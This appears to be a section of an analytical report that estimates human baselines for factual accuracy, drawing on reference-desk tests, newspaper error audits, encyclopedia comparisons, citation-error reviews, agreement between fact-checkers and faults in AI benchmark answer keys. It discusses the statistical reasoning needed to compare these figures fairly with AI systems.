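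Formal qualifications seem to matter less than one might expect. Employees of a private company, many of them library assistants or students, handled more than half of the North Carolina sessions. The reviewers found them less courteous and patient than the libraries' own staff, but not significantly less accurate. In the Californian study, too, librarians' education and experience didn't predict accuracy. A baseline should still describe the staff, but answers from a desk without professional librarians aren't necessarily less accurate.

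### Volunteers on Wikipedia

Pnina Shachaf used real questions to compare librarians with the amateurs who volunteer at the Wikipedia Reference Desk, a forum for questions on almost any topic. According to Phoebe, in *Wikipedia Reference Desk quality analyzed*, the 2009 study covered 77 questions from April 2007, which had drawn 357 responses. Of the factual questions that Shachaf's coders could grade, the volunteers got 55% right and 26% wrong, and failed to agree on an answer to the other 18%.

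Shachaf concluded that the volunteers' answers were about as good as those of a traditional reference service. For accuracy, this conclusion depends on comparing the volunteers' answers to real questions with the 55% from covert tests of librarians. A better comparison is Radford and Connaway's figure of 78% for librarians answering real questions in almost the same period, which puts the volunteers more than 20 points lower. The size of the difference is uncertain because the sample is small and, as Shachaf acknowledged, people may bring different questions to Wikipedia than to a library.

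It also depends on treating a whole discussion as one answer. Shachaf found that the combined answer was as accurate as a librarian's, but individual messages were not. Questions received an average of 4.6 responses, so the person asking had to work out which to believe.

### Why the two designs disagree

Easier questions could account for the whole 35 points. Agosto and Anderton found 93.6% accuracy in a covert test, so easy questions can produce a score above 90% even when the grading is independent. But they picked five simple questions from a list of eight that students had really asked, so their result doesn't show that the average real question is that easy.

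Part of the gap may also come from when the studies were done. Hernon and McClure's librarians worked with printed sources in the 1980s, while those in the later studies increasingly had the web. The rise that Radford and Connaway found within about five years suggests that differences between 1986 and 1998 reflect a change in tools as well as a change in method.

The grading rule is a less likely cause. Dudak changed only the rule and raised the Maryland result by 26 points, but Saxton and Richardson used the same strict rule as Hernon and McClure and still found over 90% accuracy.

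Lenient judging could explain some of the difference, but how much depends on who the judges were. Pomerantz and colleagues suspected that their reviewers were generous, despite instructions to be honest, because they were grading colleagues. Even if they were generous, the reviewers put only 52.3% of sessions in the top category. Saxton and Richardson's panel came from outside the libraries, so loyalty to colleagues can't be the main reason for that study's high result.

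Users are probably more lenient than librarians. Jardine, in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, surveyed 100 people who had just asked a question at a university library in Albany, New York. She found that 94 said they had received a satisfactory answer, and five of the other six were still very satisfied with the librarian. Of the 100, 99 would go back to the same librarian. Users are poor judges of accuracy because someone who could reliably spot a wrong answer would seldom have needed to ask.

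In Owens's *Comparison of Librarian and Patron Ratings of Synchronous Chat Interactions*, users of two American university libraries gave the top rating to 86.3% of 710 chats, while librarians put only 56.2% of the same chats in the top band. In one chat, a user asked for a good book on teaching young people about protest and was told that there might be some articles in "the main search engine" and probably no recent books. The librarians gave this chat the lowest possible score, and the user gave it the highest. The 30-point gap is a good reason not to use satisfaction as a substitute for accuracy, though it doesn't measure how lenient users were about facts, since the librarians were also marking courtesy and follow-up.

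Reviewers may also miss errors because they don't look up the answers. In North Carolina, they took 20 to 40 minutes to review 12 transcripts, or roughly two to three minutes each, including the time to fill out a 14-question form. That is enough time to notice a careless search or an answer that contradicts what the reviewer already knows, but rarely enough to research the question again.

The North Carolina reviewers could have missed many wrong answers because of this, but probably not enough to account for the whole difference from Hernon and McClure's test, in which 24.6% of replies contained wrong data. The reviewers marked 4.9% of sessions as incorrect, so they would have had to miss four out of five wrong answers for the true rate to be 24.6%. That seems unlikely for experienced librarians, especially as most of the answers they checked for a source had an authoritative one. If they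 missed half, the true rate was about 10%.

Easier questions are therefore the best-supported explanation, though better tools and unchecked answers probably contributed. The evidence doesn't show exactly how many of the 35 points each factor explains. To measure that, researchers would need to take a random sample of real questions, grade the original answers against a key they had researched independently, and have proxies ask the same questions again.

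### An agency's own monitoring beside an outside test

The Canada Revenue Agency's help line comes closer to such a comparison, because the agency and outside auditors have both tested it repeatedly. The Auditor General of Canada (2017) made 255 calls using 17 general questions and received wrong answers 29% of the time. The agency's main monitoring programme had reported a 6% error rate for 2016.

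Strict grading by the auditors doesn't explain this. They accepted a referral to a more senior employee as a correct answer, and they borrowed some questions from the agency's own tests. One of these asked how long a landlord must keep the purchase papers for a rental property. The right answer was "indefinitely", and 66% of the replies were wrong.

The 6% was probably well below the usual error rate, because most staff knew about the assessment. In one method, an assessor sat beside the employee and listened to the call. In another, colleagues phoned posing as members of the public, but employees said they often recognised the voice, and in many cases the telephone display showed that the call came from a testing line. The agency could listen without the employee's knowledge at only three of its nine call centres, and only to employees who had volunteered. A separate test by the agency in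 the same year found 20% of answers wrong on the individual and business lines.

The Canada Revenue Agency has since begun recording calls, which lets it review ordinary ones. It reported 94% accuracy for 2024–25 in its briefing to Parliament, and 92% for the following year to date in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025). Recordings don't guarantee a careful review, though. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that one evaluator had rated a call accurate after assessing only one of the employee's answers, even though the others were wrong.

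Even so, a short calculation shows that the mix of calls can account for most of the distance between the agency's figures and the auditors' 17% for general questions about individual taxes. About 80% of calls concern the caller's own account. With the accuracy that the auditors found in recorded calls (93% on account questions, 50% on general ones), overall accuracy is

0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 50% = 84%.

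This matches the 84% that the auditors found when they regraded the agency's own sample of such calls. If staff had answered only 17% of the general questions correctly, the overall figure would still have been 78%. An average over all calls can therefore look good even when most people with a general tax question get a wrong answer.

The drop from 50% on callers' general questions to 17% on the auditors' questions is harder to interpret. The auditors' questions were probably more difficult, because they were all about tax, while callers' general questions included requests for another office's contact details. The 17% also comes from only 50 calls, as the agency points out, and the 50% may come from as few as eight.

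If a chatbot can't see taxpayers' accounts, the fair baseline for deciding whether to let it answer the public is the staff's accuracy on callers' general questions, not the agency's 92%. The auditors' 50% is a rough first estimate of that accuracy. The agency's own chatbot was limited to general information when the auditors tested it.

Accuracy on real questions shows how well a service usually performs, so it is the right baseline for a chatbot that will receive the same mix of questions. For a library desk that gets mostly simple factual questions, that baseline may be about 90%. A chatbot that got 70% of them right would be less accurate than the staff, even though it beat the 55 percent rule. Accuracy on test questions shows how well staff handle harder questions, including those that users have already failed to answer themselves.

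## Error audits of newspapers, encyclopedias and scholarly citations

People also get facts from publications, whose writers have more time than a librarian answering a visitor and often have an editor. In the largest audit of American newspapers, people who appeared in the stories found factual errors in 48% of them. In 2005, experts found about three inaccuracies per science entry in Encyclopaedia Britannica and about four in Wikipedia. In medical journals, about one citation in six doesn't support the statement it accompanies. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which kind of publication is least accurate.

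### Asking the people in the story

Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota ran the first newspaper audit in 1936. He clipped 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis dailies, mailed them to people named in them, and asked them to identify any errors. This method needs no answer key, because the people in a story know how to spell their names, what they said and when a meeting they attended took place.

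Charnley's sources found errors in 46% of the stories. *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) reports that the sources complained most about errors of meaning, followed by wrong names and titles. They also recognised many of the errors from earlier articles, which suggests that reporters were copying them.

Researchers have used roughly the same method since. Stray reproduces a table of eight audits from 1936 to 2005, in which the share of stories with errors ranges from 41% to 61%. The lowest figure comes from weekly newspapers in Oklahoma, whose reporters had more time, and the highest from Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the largest of the eight audits.

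Maier's team sent out 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers and got 3,287 back. The 61% includes subjective errors, such as missing essential information or a sensational tone. Factual errors, such as wrong names, numbers or quotations, appeared in 48% of the stories. This is the better figure to compare with an AI system's factual accuracy because careful people can disagree about whether a story is sensational.

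According to Newswatch's *New revelation*, the researchers took every signed, locally produced news story from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400 from a newspaper. They waited until they had all 400 before mailing questionnaires, so that reporters, like the librarians in covert tests, wouldn't know about the audit.

*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the audit with five regional newspapers in each country. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones. The Swiss result is significantly worse than the American one, perhaps because at least two full-time editors traditionally check an American story, while European reporters tend to review each other's work. Porlezza and colleagues also suggest that Swiss sources may be less willing to overlook a mistake.

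### Missing replies, interested sources and small errors

All three percentages are shares of the stories that sources returned, and many sources never replied. The true share among all stories sent out depends on what the missing replies would have contained. The last two columns of this table show the lowest and highest values it could take.

| Country | Stories sent | Replies | Factual errors, share of replies | Share of all stories if no missing story had an error | Share of all stories if every missing story had one |
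| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 33% | 65% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 8% | 93% |

People with a complaint may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire, in which case 48% is too high. Even so, at least a third of the American stories contained something that a source considered a factual error. The Italian audit supports almost no conclusions, and Porlezza and colleagues call it exploratory.

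Sources may also be wrong about what counts as an error. According to a 2006 article in Neue Zürcher Zeitung, sources are usually too closely involved to judge accuracy perfectly, so the error rates may be somewhat exaggerated. In 1982, William Tillinghast showed sources' complaints to the reporters who had written the stories. Many reporters, especially younger ones, insisted they had been right, and Tillinghast concluded that much of what people perceive as error is a difference of opinion.

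This objection is most convincing for misquotations and bad headlines. A politician who regrets a remark has a motive to say the reporter misquoted it, but little reason to lie about the date of a meeting. Misquotations were also the most common factual error in the American audit, where sources reported them in 21% of stories, followed by wrong headlines at 15%.

Leaving out those two categories gives a stricter measure, by which between 13% and 45% of stories would count as flawed. The rate is at least 13% because wrong numbers, the most common of the remaining errors, affected that share of stories. It would be 45%, the sum of the remaining categories, if no story had more than one of these kinds of error. The published figures don't allow a more precise estimate.

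Bias can also work in the newspapers' favour. In an audit of two West Coast dailies, William Blankenburg found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. Sources can also only correct what they know about. A council member will notice that she was misquoted, but may not notice that the story gives the wrong length for a bridge she discussed.

The best evidence that sources aren't inventing most of the errors comes from Ireland, where researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009. Porlezza and colleagues report that 25 items had no errors, so 54% had at least one. With so few items, chance could move that figure by about 13 points either way, but only a much larger shift would suggest that sources' grievances explain the American 48%. Checking every fact against an official record would be even more rigorous, but most facts in a news story have no such record.

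Most of the errors were small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), American sources rated factual errors 2.8 on average and Swiss sources rated them 2.5. In a separate survey of 134 people who had appeared in Irish newspaper stories, only 3.4% rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. The 48% figure is therefore a suitable baseline only for an AI audit that also counts misspelled names and wrong job titles. An audit that counts only serious errors needs a much lower baseline.

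### From stories to claims

If each story has 20 checkable claims and errors are independent, errors in 48% of stories correspond to errors in about 3% of claims (1 − 0.52^(1/20)).

A later study by Maier lets us check this estimate because it counted errors as well as flawed stories. According to Slate, sources returned about 69% of 3,600 stories from ten newspapers and marked 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 of them. That is about 1.05 errors per returned story, or about 5% of claims if each story contains 20 claims.

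The second estimate is higher because errors cluster. The flawed stories averaged 2.1 errors each. If 5% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, about two-thirds of stories would contain at least one error, but only about half did.

Both estimates depend heavily on the assumed number of claims, which neither study reports.

| Checkable claims per story | Claims wrong, estimated from the 48% | Claims wrong, estimated from 1.05 errors per story |
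| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Assuming 20 claims per story, a rough baseline for local news is therefore that 3% to 5% of claims are wrong, mostly in minor ways. The true figure could be higher because a story contains much that its source can't check.

Journalists' audits of AI answers about the news usually count flawed answers rather than flawed claims, so their results can't be compared directly with this baseline. They can be compared directly with the 48% figure only if the answers are about as long as news stories.

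### Why corrections don't measure errors

Counting newspapers' published corrections would miss most flawed stories, though it would take much less work than surveying thousands of sources. Maier's later study found that newspapers had corrected only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, or 1.9%. The best of the ten newspapers corrected 4.2%.

Part of the reason is that newspapers seldom hear about their mistakes. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about an error. Of those who didn't, some thought the error too trivial, some thought a correction would do little good, and some feared the newspaper would retaliate.

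Complaining made little difference, though. Of the 130 sources who said they had reported an error, four (3%) got a correction. Newspapers corrected 19 (1.7%) of the other 1,090 stories. Editors may have disagreed that some of these were errors, or the complaints may never have reached the right person. Maier restricted the study to factual errors, such as wrong names and addresses, to leave less room for disagreement.

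Newspapers correct so few of their errors that a change in the number of corrections is very weak evidence of a change in accuracy. A newspaper that went from correcting 2% of its flawed stories to correcting 18% would publish nine times as many corrections even if it made no more errors than before. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Over that period it began printing a phone number and an email address for reporting errors, which could account for much of the rise.

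After National Public Radio, the US public broadcaster, adopted a stricter policy on finding and correcting mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports. A drop in its journalists' accuracy alone can't explain a more than 20-fold rise in the monthly rate.

A falling number of corrections is just as hard to interpret. Poynter (2012) reports that the *Washington Post* printed more than 1,300 corrections in 2005 and 875 in 2011. The newspaper may have become more accurate, but in 2009 its ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some five years old. The earlier totals therefore left out errors that readers had already reported.

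Corrections at the *Toronto Star* rose from 695 in an earlier year (iMediaEthics, *Toronto Star Counted 695 Corrections this year*) to 1,595 in 2019 (iMediaEthics, *Toronto Star's decade of corrections*). The newspaper's public editor suspected that the causes were better tracking, more content and less copy editing. Of these, only less copy editing would make the average story less accurate.

More recent figures have similar limits. According to the *IPSO Annual Report* for 2025, the largest British press regulator received 6,534 complaints and enquiries that year, and 78% of the complaints concerned accuracy. It investigated 555 cases, since most of the rest were outside its remit. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many of the complaints were justified and how many articles the newspapers published.

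Corrections are more useful for studying what kinds of mistakes people make. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published between 2020 and 2023. In 49 of them, or 21%, the writer had used the characters for a different word that sounds the same, got the size of a number wrong ("two tons" for 20,000 tons), or used the wrong unit or period. They looked for these three kinds of error in 620 false answers from two older collections of AI hallucinations and found just one.

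The AI errors more often replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another, than the reporters' errors did. Some of the AI answers Iwamoto and colleagues used came from a model that researchers had prompted to make mistakes, so the difference may be smaller for current models in ordinary use. If the difference holds, an editor who is good at catching reporters' errors could still miss a chatbot's, because the wrong prime minister looks less odd than an implausible figure, such as a two-ton weight for a cargo ship.

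### Wikipedia and Britannica

Chatbots probably compete more closely with encyclopedias than with newspapers, because people use both chatbots and encyclopedias to look things up. The best-known comparison of encyclopedias is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in the scientific journal *Nature* in December 2005. *Nature*'s journalists chose science topics that had entries of similar length on Wikipedia, which volunteers write, and on the website of Encyclopaedia Britannica, which employs editors and commissions experts. They sent each pair of entries to a specialist in the topic without saying which encyclopedia each entry came from, and got 42 usable reviews.

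| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per entry | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept | 4 | 4 |

*Nature* presented this as a sign that Wikipedia came close to Britannica. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Britannica replied that Wikipedia had about a third more inaccuracies by *Nature*'s own count. Both descriptions fit the numbers. The tie on serious errors is weak evidence that the two encyclopedias are equally prone to them, because with only four in each, one could easily make twice as many as the other in the long run.

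Britannica also objected to how *Nature* had prepared the test. It said that the journal had sent some reviewers only part of an article, and that they then criticized it for leaving out material that the full article included. According to Britannica, other texts combined passages from different articles, or came from its yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. It also said that *Nature* hadn't checked whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct.

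*Nature* refused to retract the article. It replied that it had set out to compare what the two websites offered, which included the yearbook and the student edition. The reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia each entry came from, so their mistaken criticisms should have affected both equally.

That last answer is only partly right. If 40 of the criticisms of each encyclopedia were mistaken, the real totals would be 122 and 83, and Wikipedia would have 47% more inaccuracies instead of 32% more. Equal numbers of mistaken criticisms leave the ranking unchanged, but they make both encyclopedias look less accurate than they are and the relative gap between them look smaller. Hiding the source of an entry also would not correct for missing text if *Nature* shortened Britannica's articles more often than Wikipedia's.

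The biggest problem with comparing these totals to AI is that they include omissions as well as false statements. Dividing the three or four inaccuracies in an entry by its number of claims would therefore overstate the share of claims that are false.

Later studies have often measured accuracy and completeness separately, and their results vary considerably by subject. In 2008, Lucy Holman Rector compared nine Wikipedia history articles with other reference works and found that Wikipedia was 80% accurate and the others 95% to 96%. In 2014, Kräenbring and colleagues compared Wikipedia's drug articles with pharmacology textbooks and found the articles 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete.

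In 2008, Kevin Clauson and colleagues used a method closer to the tests of librarians: they looked up the answers to 80 questions about drugs. Wikipedia had answers to 40% of them, and Medscape Drug Reference, a professionally edited online reference, had answers to 82.5%. They found no factual errors in Wikipedia's answers and four in Medscape's.

Volunteers have rewritten much of Wikipedia since these studies, so none of the percentages describes the current version. Anyone using it as a baseline in 2026 would need to check a new sample of articles, preferably on the subjects the AI system will cover.

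### Citations that don't support the text

Readers who trust a citation rarely look up the source. Reviewers of citation accuracy call it a quotation error when the cited source doesn't support the statement, even if the author paraphrased the source instead of quoting it. They call the error major if the source contradicts the statement or is unrelated to it, and minor if the discrepancy is smaller, such as a slightly wrong percentage.

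In a 2015 review, Hannes Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined 28 studies of medical journals and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% contained a major one. Less than a sixth of the problems were indirect references, where the author cited a paper that only repeated the claim from another source.

Their 2025 update covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and its estimates are lower. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations contain an error (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% contain a major error. The drop is more likely due to the larger set of studies than to medical authors becoming more careful, since Baethge and Jergas found no significant improvement over time. Error rates varied widely between studies, and 16.9% is an average across different journals and methods, so an individual journal's rate may be well above or below it.

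If 8% of citations had major errors, a paper with 40 citations would have about three such errors on average. If the errors didn't cluster, 96% of such papers would contain at least one.

Mistakes in the reference itself are more common than quotation errors but matter less. In a review of technical editing in biomedical journals, Elizabeth Wager and Philippa Middleton found that a median of 38% of references contained a mistake in details such as an author's name, the title or the page numbers. Readers can usually still find the paper, and it may fully support the statement it is cited for. Counting these mistakes together with quotation errors would make medical authors look far less reliable about facts than they are.

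AI systems have become known for citing papers that don't exist, which is a different kind of error. The 16.9% figure barely reflects how often people do this, because graders can check a quotation only against a source that exists. An audit of an AI system should therefore report separately the share of the system's references that don't exist. It can then compare the rest with the human figures of 16.9% for all quotation errors and 8.0% for major ones, provided its graders also read the cited sources and apply the same definitions.

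## How often professional fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers, who investigate public claims and publish a verdict on each one, seem an obvious human baseline for factual accuracy. Researchers seldom measure how often fact-checkers are wrong, because they usually treat the fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. Researchers can instead measure how often two fact-checkers agree about the same claim. Leading American fact-checkers gave the same rating to 64% of the claims they had both checked in one comparison and 70% in another, and very rarely contradicted each other outright.

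Agreement is an imperfect substitute for accuracy, since two fact-checkers who trust the same faulty statistic will agree and both be wrong. Contradictions are more informative, because at least one of the two fact-checkers must be wrong. If they contradict each other on 10% of claims, their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because the 5% doesn't include claims on which they made the same mistake.

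Even close studies of fact-checkers' work tend not to measure its accuracy. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) compared 858 fact-checks by the American fact-checker PolitiFact with 24 criteria for good practice, but didn't assess whether the ratings were correct. EFCSN, an association of European fact-checkers, has cited data showing that mistaken demotions of fact-checked posts made up 3.15% of complaints about demotion on Facebook. Because this is a share of complaints rather than verdicts, it doesn't show how often fact-checkers are wrong.

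### Agreement beyond chance

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire. The Washington Post's Fact Checker gives misleading claims one to four Pinocchios. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, converted both to a common scale and found that the two organisations had both checked only about one statement in ten. The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024), a critical commentary from the conservative Family Research Council, reports that the two fact-checkers in Lim's study had 77 claims in common and gave the same rating, on a five-point scale, to 49 of them (64%).

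Some of those matches would have happened even if both had assigned their ratings at random. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each rating. If two fact-checkers each rate half of all claims False and spread the rest evenly over four other ratings, they will match by chance on 0.5² + 4 × 0.125², or 31%, of claims.

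Lim published a kappa of 0.47. The two fact-checkers agreed 64% of the time, so this kappa implies that they would have agreed about 31% of the time by chance ((0.636 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314) = 0.47). Their agreement was therefore a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Some accounts of Lim's work give a kappa of 0.52 instead. This figure comes from the abstract of a 2017 preprint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* The preprint covered slightly fewer claims, and its abstract described the agreement as much lower than social scientists accept when they classify data. The published abstract is milder, reporting that the fact-checkers did fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but agreed much less often on claims in the Half True or Mostly False range.

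### Different ratings but few contradictions

The preprint also reported that 14 of 70 claims had received "completely opposite" ratings, which led to headlines about fact-checkers who can't agree on what is true. But Poynter (2017) pointed out that Lim's table contained no claim that one organisation had rated entirely true and the other entirely false. Lim had divided each scale into a true side and a false side, counting Half True and Two Pinocchios as true and Mostly False and Three Pinocchios as false, and treated ratings on different sides as opposites. Seven of the 14 claims had received neighbouring ratings that fell on either side of this divide.

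PolitiFact's ratings don't correspond clearly to the Washington Post's. PolitiFact's editor told Poynter that Two Pinocchios could be equivalent to either Half True or Mostly False. If so, some of the disagreements in Lim's data came from converting one scale to the other.

A larger comparison found even fewer contradictions. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, a website that investigates rumours, had checked between 2016 and 2022. Of 749 matching claims, 521 (69.6%) had identical ratings. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

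| Reason for different ratings | Pairs | Share of all 749 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snopes had used a finer scale, with ratings such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 | 13.1% |
| The fact-checkers had focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 | 7.9% |
| The claims were similar, but differed in a key detail | 57 | 7.6% |
| Snopes had checked too early to reach a verdict | 13 | 1.7% |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0.1% |

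The one contradiction was about a column by the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, and PolitiFact took it to mean any American.

Only some of these reasons justify excluding pairs from the comparison. The 57 pairs with different key details should be excluded because they weren't the same claim. In one of them, Snopes had confirmed that five people died during the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and PolitiFact had rejected a claim that only one did. Excluding the 98 pairs where Snopes had used a rating that PolitiFact doesn't have is also reasonable. That leaves 594 pairs, of which 88% had identical ratings.

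The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both found that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%, but Snopes rated the claim False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because their office budgets had gone up. The two articles report the same facts, but an answer key built only from the ratings would differ depending on which organisation's ratings were used.

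Even the 88% may be too high. Lee and colleagues read only the pairs with different ratings, so they wouldn't have noticed when the software matched two different claims that both happened to be false. Such errors are probably common, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are wrong. Only 11% of PolitiFact's ratings were True or Mostly True.

The organisations also read each other's work. In April 2021, Snopes gave an Unproven rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False and cited Snopes's article. Consulting each other may well make fact-checkers more accurate, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that either is right.

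*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of statements that Donald Trump made during his first term as president. Across 109 statements rated by both the Washington Post and PolitiFact, the two outlets' severity ratings correlated at only 0.45. For example, the Post gave Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection its worst rating, Four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

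Markowitz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fact-checkers agreed almost completely on whether statements were true or false. Their main comparison is weak evidence for this, because the Post's database contained only false and misleading statements. The comparison could reveal a contradiction only if the database included a statement that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. The researchers searched the database for the wording of 64 such statements and found one. The Post may have judged the other 63 to be true, or it may never have checked them.

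A smaller test in the same study is more convincing. Of 100 random PolitiFact fact-checks, FactCheck.org had covered 21, and Snopes had covered eight of those 21. The fact-checkers never disagreed about whether a statement was true. However, even if they disagreed about 13% of statements in general, a sample of 21 would have about a 5% chance of containing no disagreements.

The same evidence can therefore look like poor or near-perfect agreement, depending on what counts as a match. Lim required the same rating and then subtracted the agreement expected by chance, while Lee and colleagues ended up counting only outright contradictions. Both methods are legitimate. If an AI system has to reproduce the exact rating, the relevant human figure is 64% to 70%. If it only has to avoid calling a true claim false or a false claim true, the figure is probably much higher.

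Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. Suppose two fact-checkers each rate 90% of claims false and 10% true, and agree on 91% of them. Because both rate most claims false, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.5.

Part of the disagreement comes from the claims themselves. Nieminen and Sankari found that 33% of PolitiFact's fact-checks gave a single rating to a statement containing several claims. If one half of a statement is true and the other false, the rating depends on which half the fact-checker considers more important. Nieminen and Sankari considered the statement impossible to check in another 11% of cases, for example because it was vague or about the future. The question of when Swiss women got the vote has none of these problems, so fact-checkers would presumably agree much more often on ordinary factual questions.

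The results may not apply to other fact-checkers either, because the comparisons above cover only four, all American. Ryan (2026), in *Three times as many fact-checking projects stopped as started in 2025*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026.

### Ratings of whole articles

Published fact-checks overlap so little that some researchers hire fact-checkers and give them all the same material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers rated 207 news articles as true, misleading or false, or said they weren't sure. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring ones its software identified as likely to be misleading. The fact-checkers worked independently and could spend up to 30 minutes researching each article.

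All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 102 of the 207 articles (49.3%). Two of the three agreed on another 87 (42.0%), and all three gave different verdicts on 18 (8.7%). Their agreement was 0.38 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

A randomly chosen pair of these fact-checkers gave the same verdict 63% of the time, which is close to Lim's 64%. The rate of unanimous agreement is lower because three people all agree less often than two do. Kappa is lower than Lim's because chance agreement was higher, at about 41%.

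These counts also give a rough score for a single fact-checker, measured against the other two on articles where those two agreed. There are 393 such cases, three for each unanimous article and one for each article with a two-to-one split. The remaining fact-checker gave the same verdict in 306 of them, or 78%. An AI system that matched the shared verdict of two professionals 78% of the time would be doing as well as a third professional, even though it might be reported as getting 22% of articles wrong.

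Allen and colleagues first had the fact-checkers discuss a trial batch of 20 articles, and concluded that the fact-checkers had reasons for disagreeing, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. The fact-checkers agreed less about political articles. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.56 for those articles and 0.69 for the rest.

Averaging several fact-checkers' verdicts makes an answer key more stable, but it would not correct a misconception they share. The correlation between individual fact-checkers' scores was 0.62 across all articles. A separate panel of four journalists rated the same articles, and the correlation between the two panels' average scores was 0.81.

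Groups of ordinary people can agree with fact-checkers surprisingly well. Allen and colleagues showed 1,128 Americans only the headline and opening sentence of articles. Individual participants often misjudged the headlines, but the average score from a group of about ten correlated with the average of three fact-checkers' scores about as well as the fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another. This comparison slightly favors the groups, because the average of three fact-checkers' scores is easier to match than any one fact-checker's scores.

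Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed verdicts on articles within about a day of publication, before any fact-checking organisation was likely to have covered the story. They hired six professionals from national news outlets and used the most common verdict as the answer key. According to The Washington Stand, four to six of them rated each of 265 articles, and they were unanimous on 44.6%, with a kappa of 0.42.

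Unanimity falls as a panel grows, so the low unanimity is weaker evidence that fact-checking is subjective than The Washington Stand suggests. If each of five fact-checkers independently gives the usual verdict 85% of the time, they will all do so for only 44% of articles. For a panel of three to reach 49%, each member needs to give the usual verdict only 79% of the time. Aslett's fact-checkers therefore probably agreed slightly more than Allen's did, which fits their higher kappa. One likely reason is that Aslett and colleagues combined "false" and "misleading" into one category, so fact-checkers could not disagree about which of the two applied.

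### Errors in the answer key

Most tests of AI systems' factual accuracy use short questions with a single answer, which leave less room for disagreement, but their answer keys still contain errors. OpenAI audited the key to SimpleQA, its set of 4,326 such questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how one person wrote each question and answer, and a second person answered the question independently. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions.

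| Result of the third person's answer | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Matched the key | 944 |
| Correct, but the grading software marked it wrong | 15 |
| Incomplete, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| Contradicted the source that the person had cited | 6 |
| Revealed a problem with the question or the key | 28 |

Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the answer key is faulty. Only a few of these answers may be plainly false. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. For others, there were two correct answers or reputable sources gave different dates.

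The 3% could be too low, because all three people may have relied on the same mistaken source. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar set of 2,104 questions. People verified the answers, but each answer also had to appear in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia is wrong, a system would get credit for repeating the error and lose a point for giving the true answer.

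If 3% of a key is faulty, a perfect system will score about 97%. More generally, a system with true accuracy a will score about 0.97 × a, provided it never gives the key's faulty answer. These faults matter much more for accurate systems than for inaccurate ones, as the following figures show for systems that answer every question.

| True accuracy | Score against the key | True wrong-answer rate | Apparent wrong-answer rate |
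| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 38.8% | 60% | 61.2% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 10% | 12.7% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 0% | 3.0% |

Faulty answers in SimpleQA's answer key lowered the best models' scores by only about a point in 2024, when those models scored around 40%. But the same key would make a system that is right 99% of the time appear to be wrong about 4% of the time instead of 1%. A system that scores 99% against this key must have given some of the key's faulty answers.

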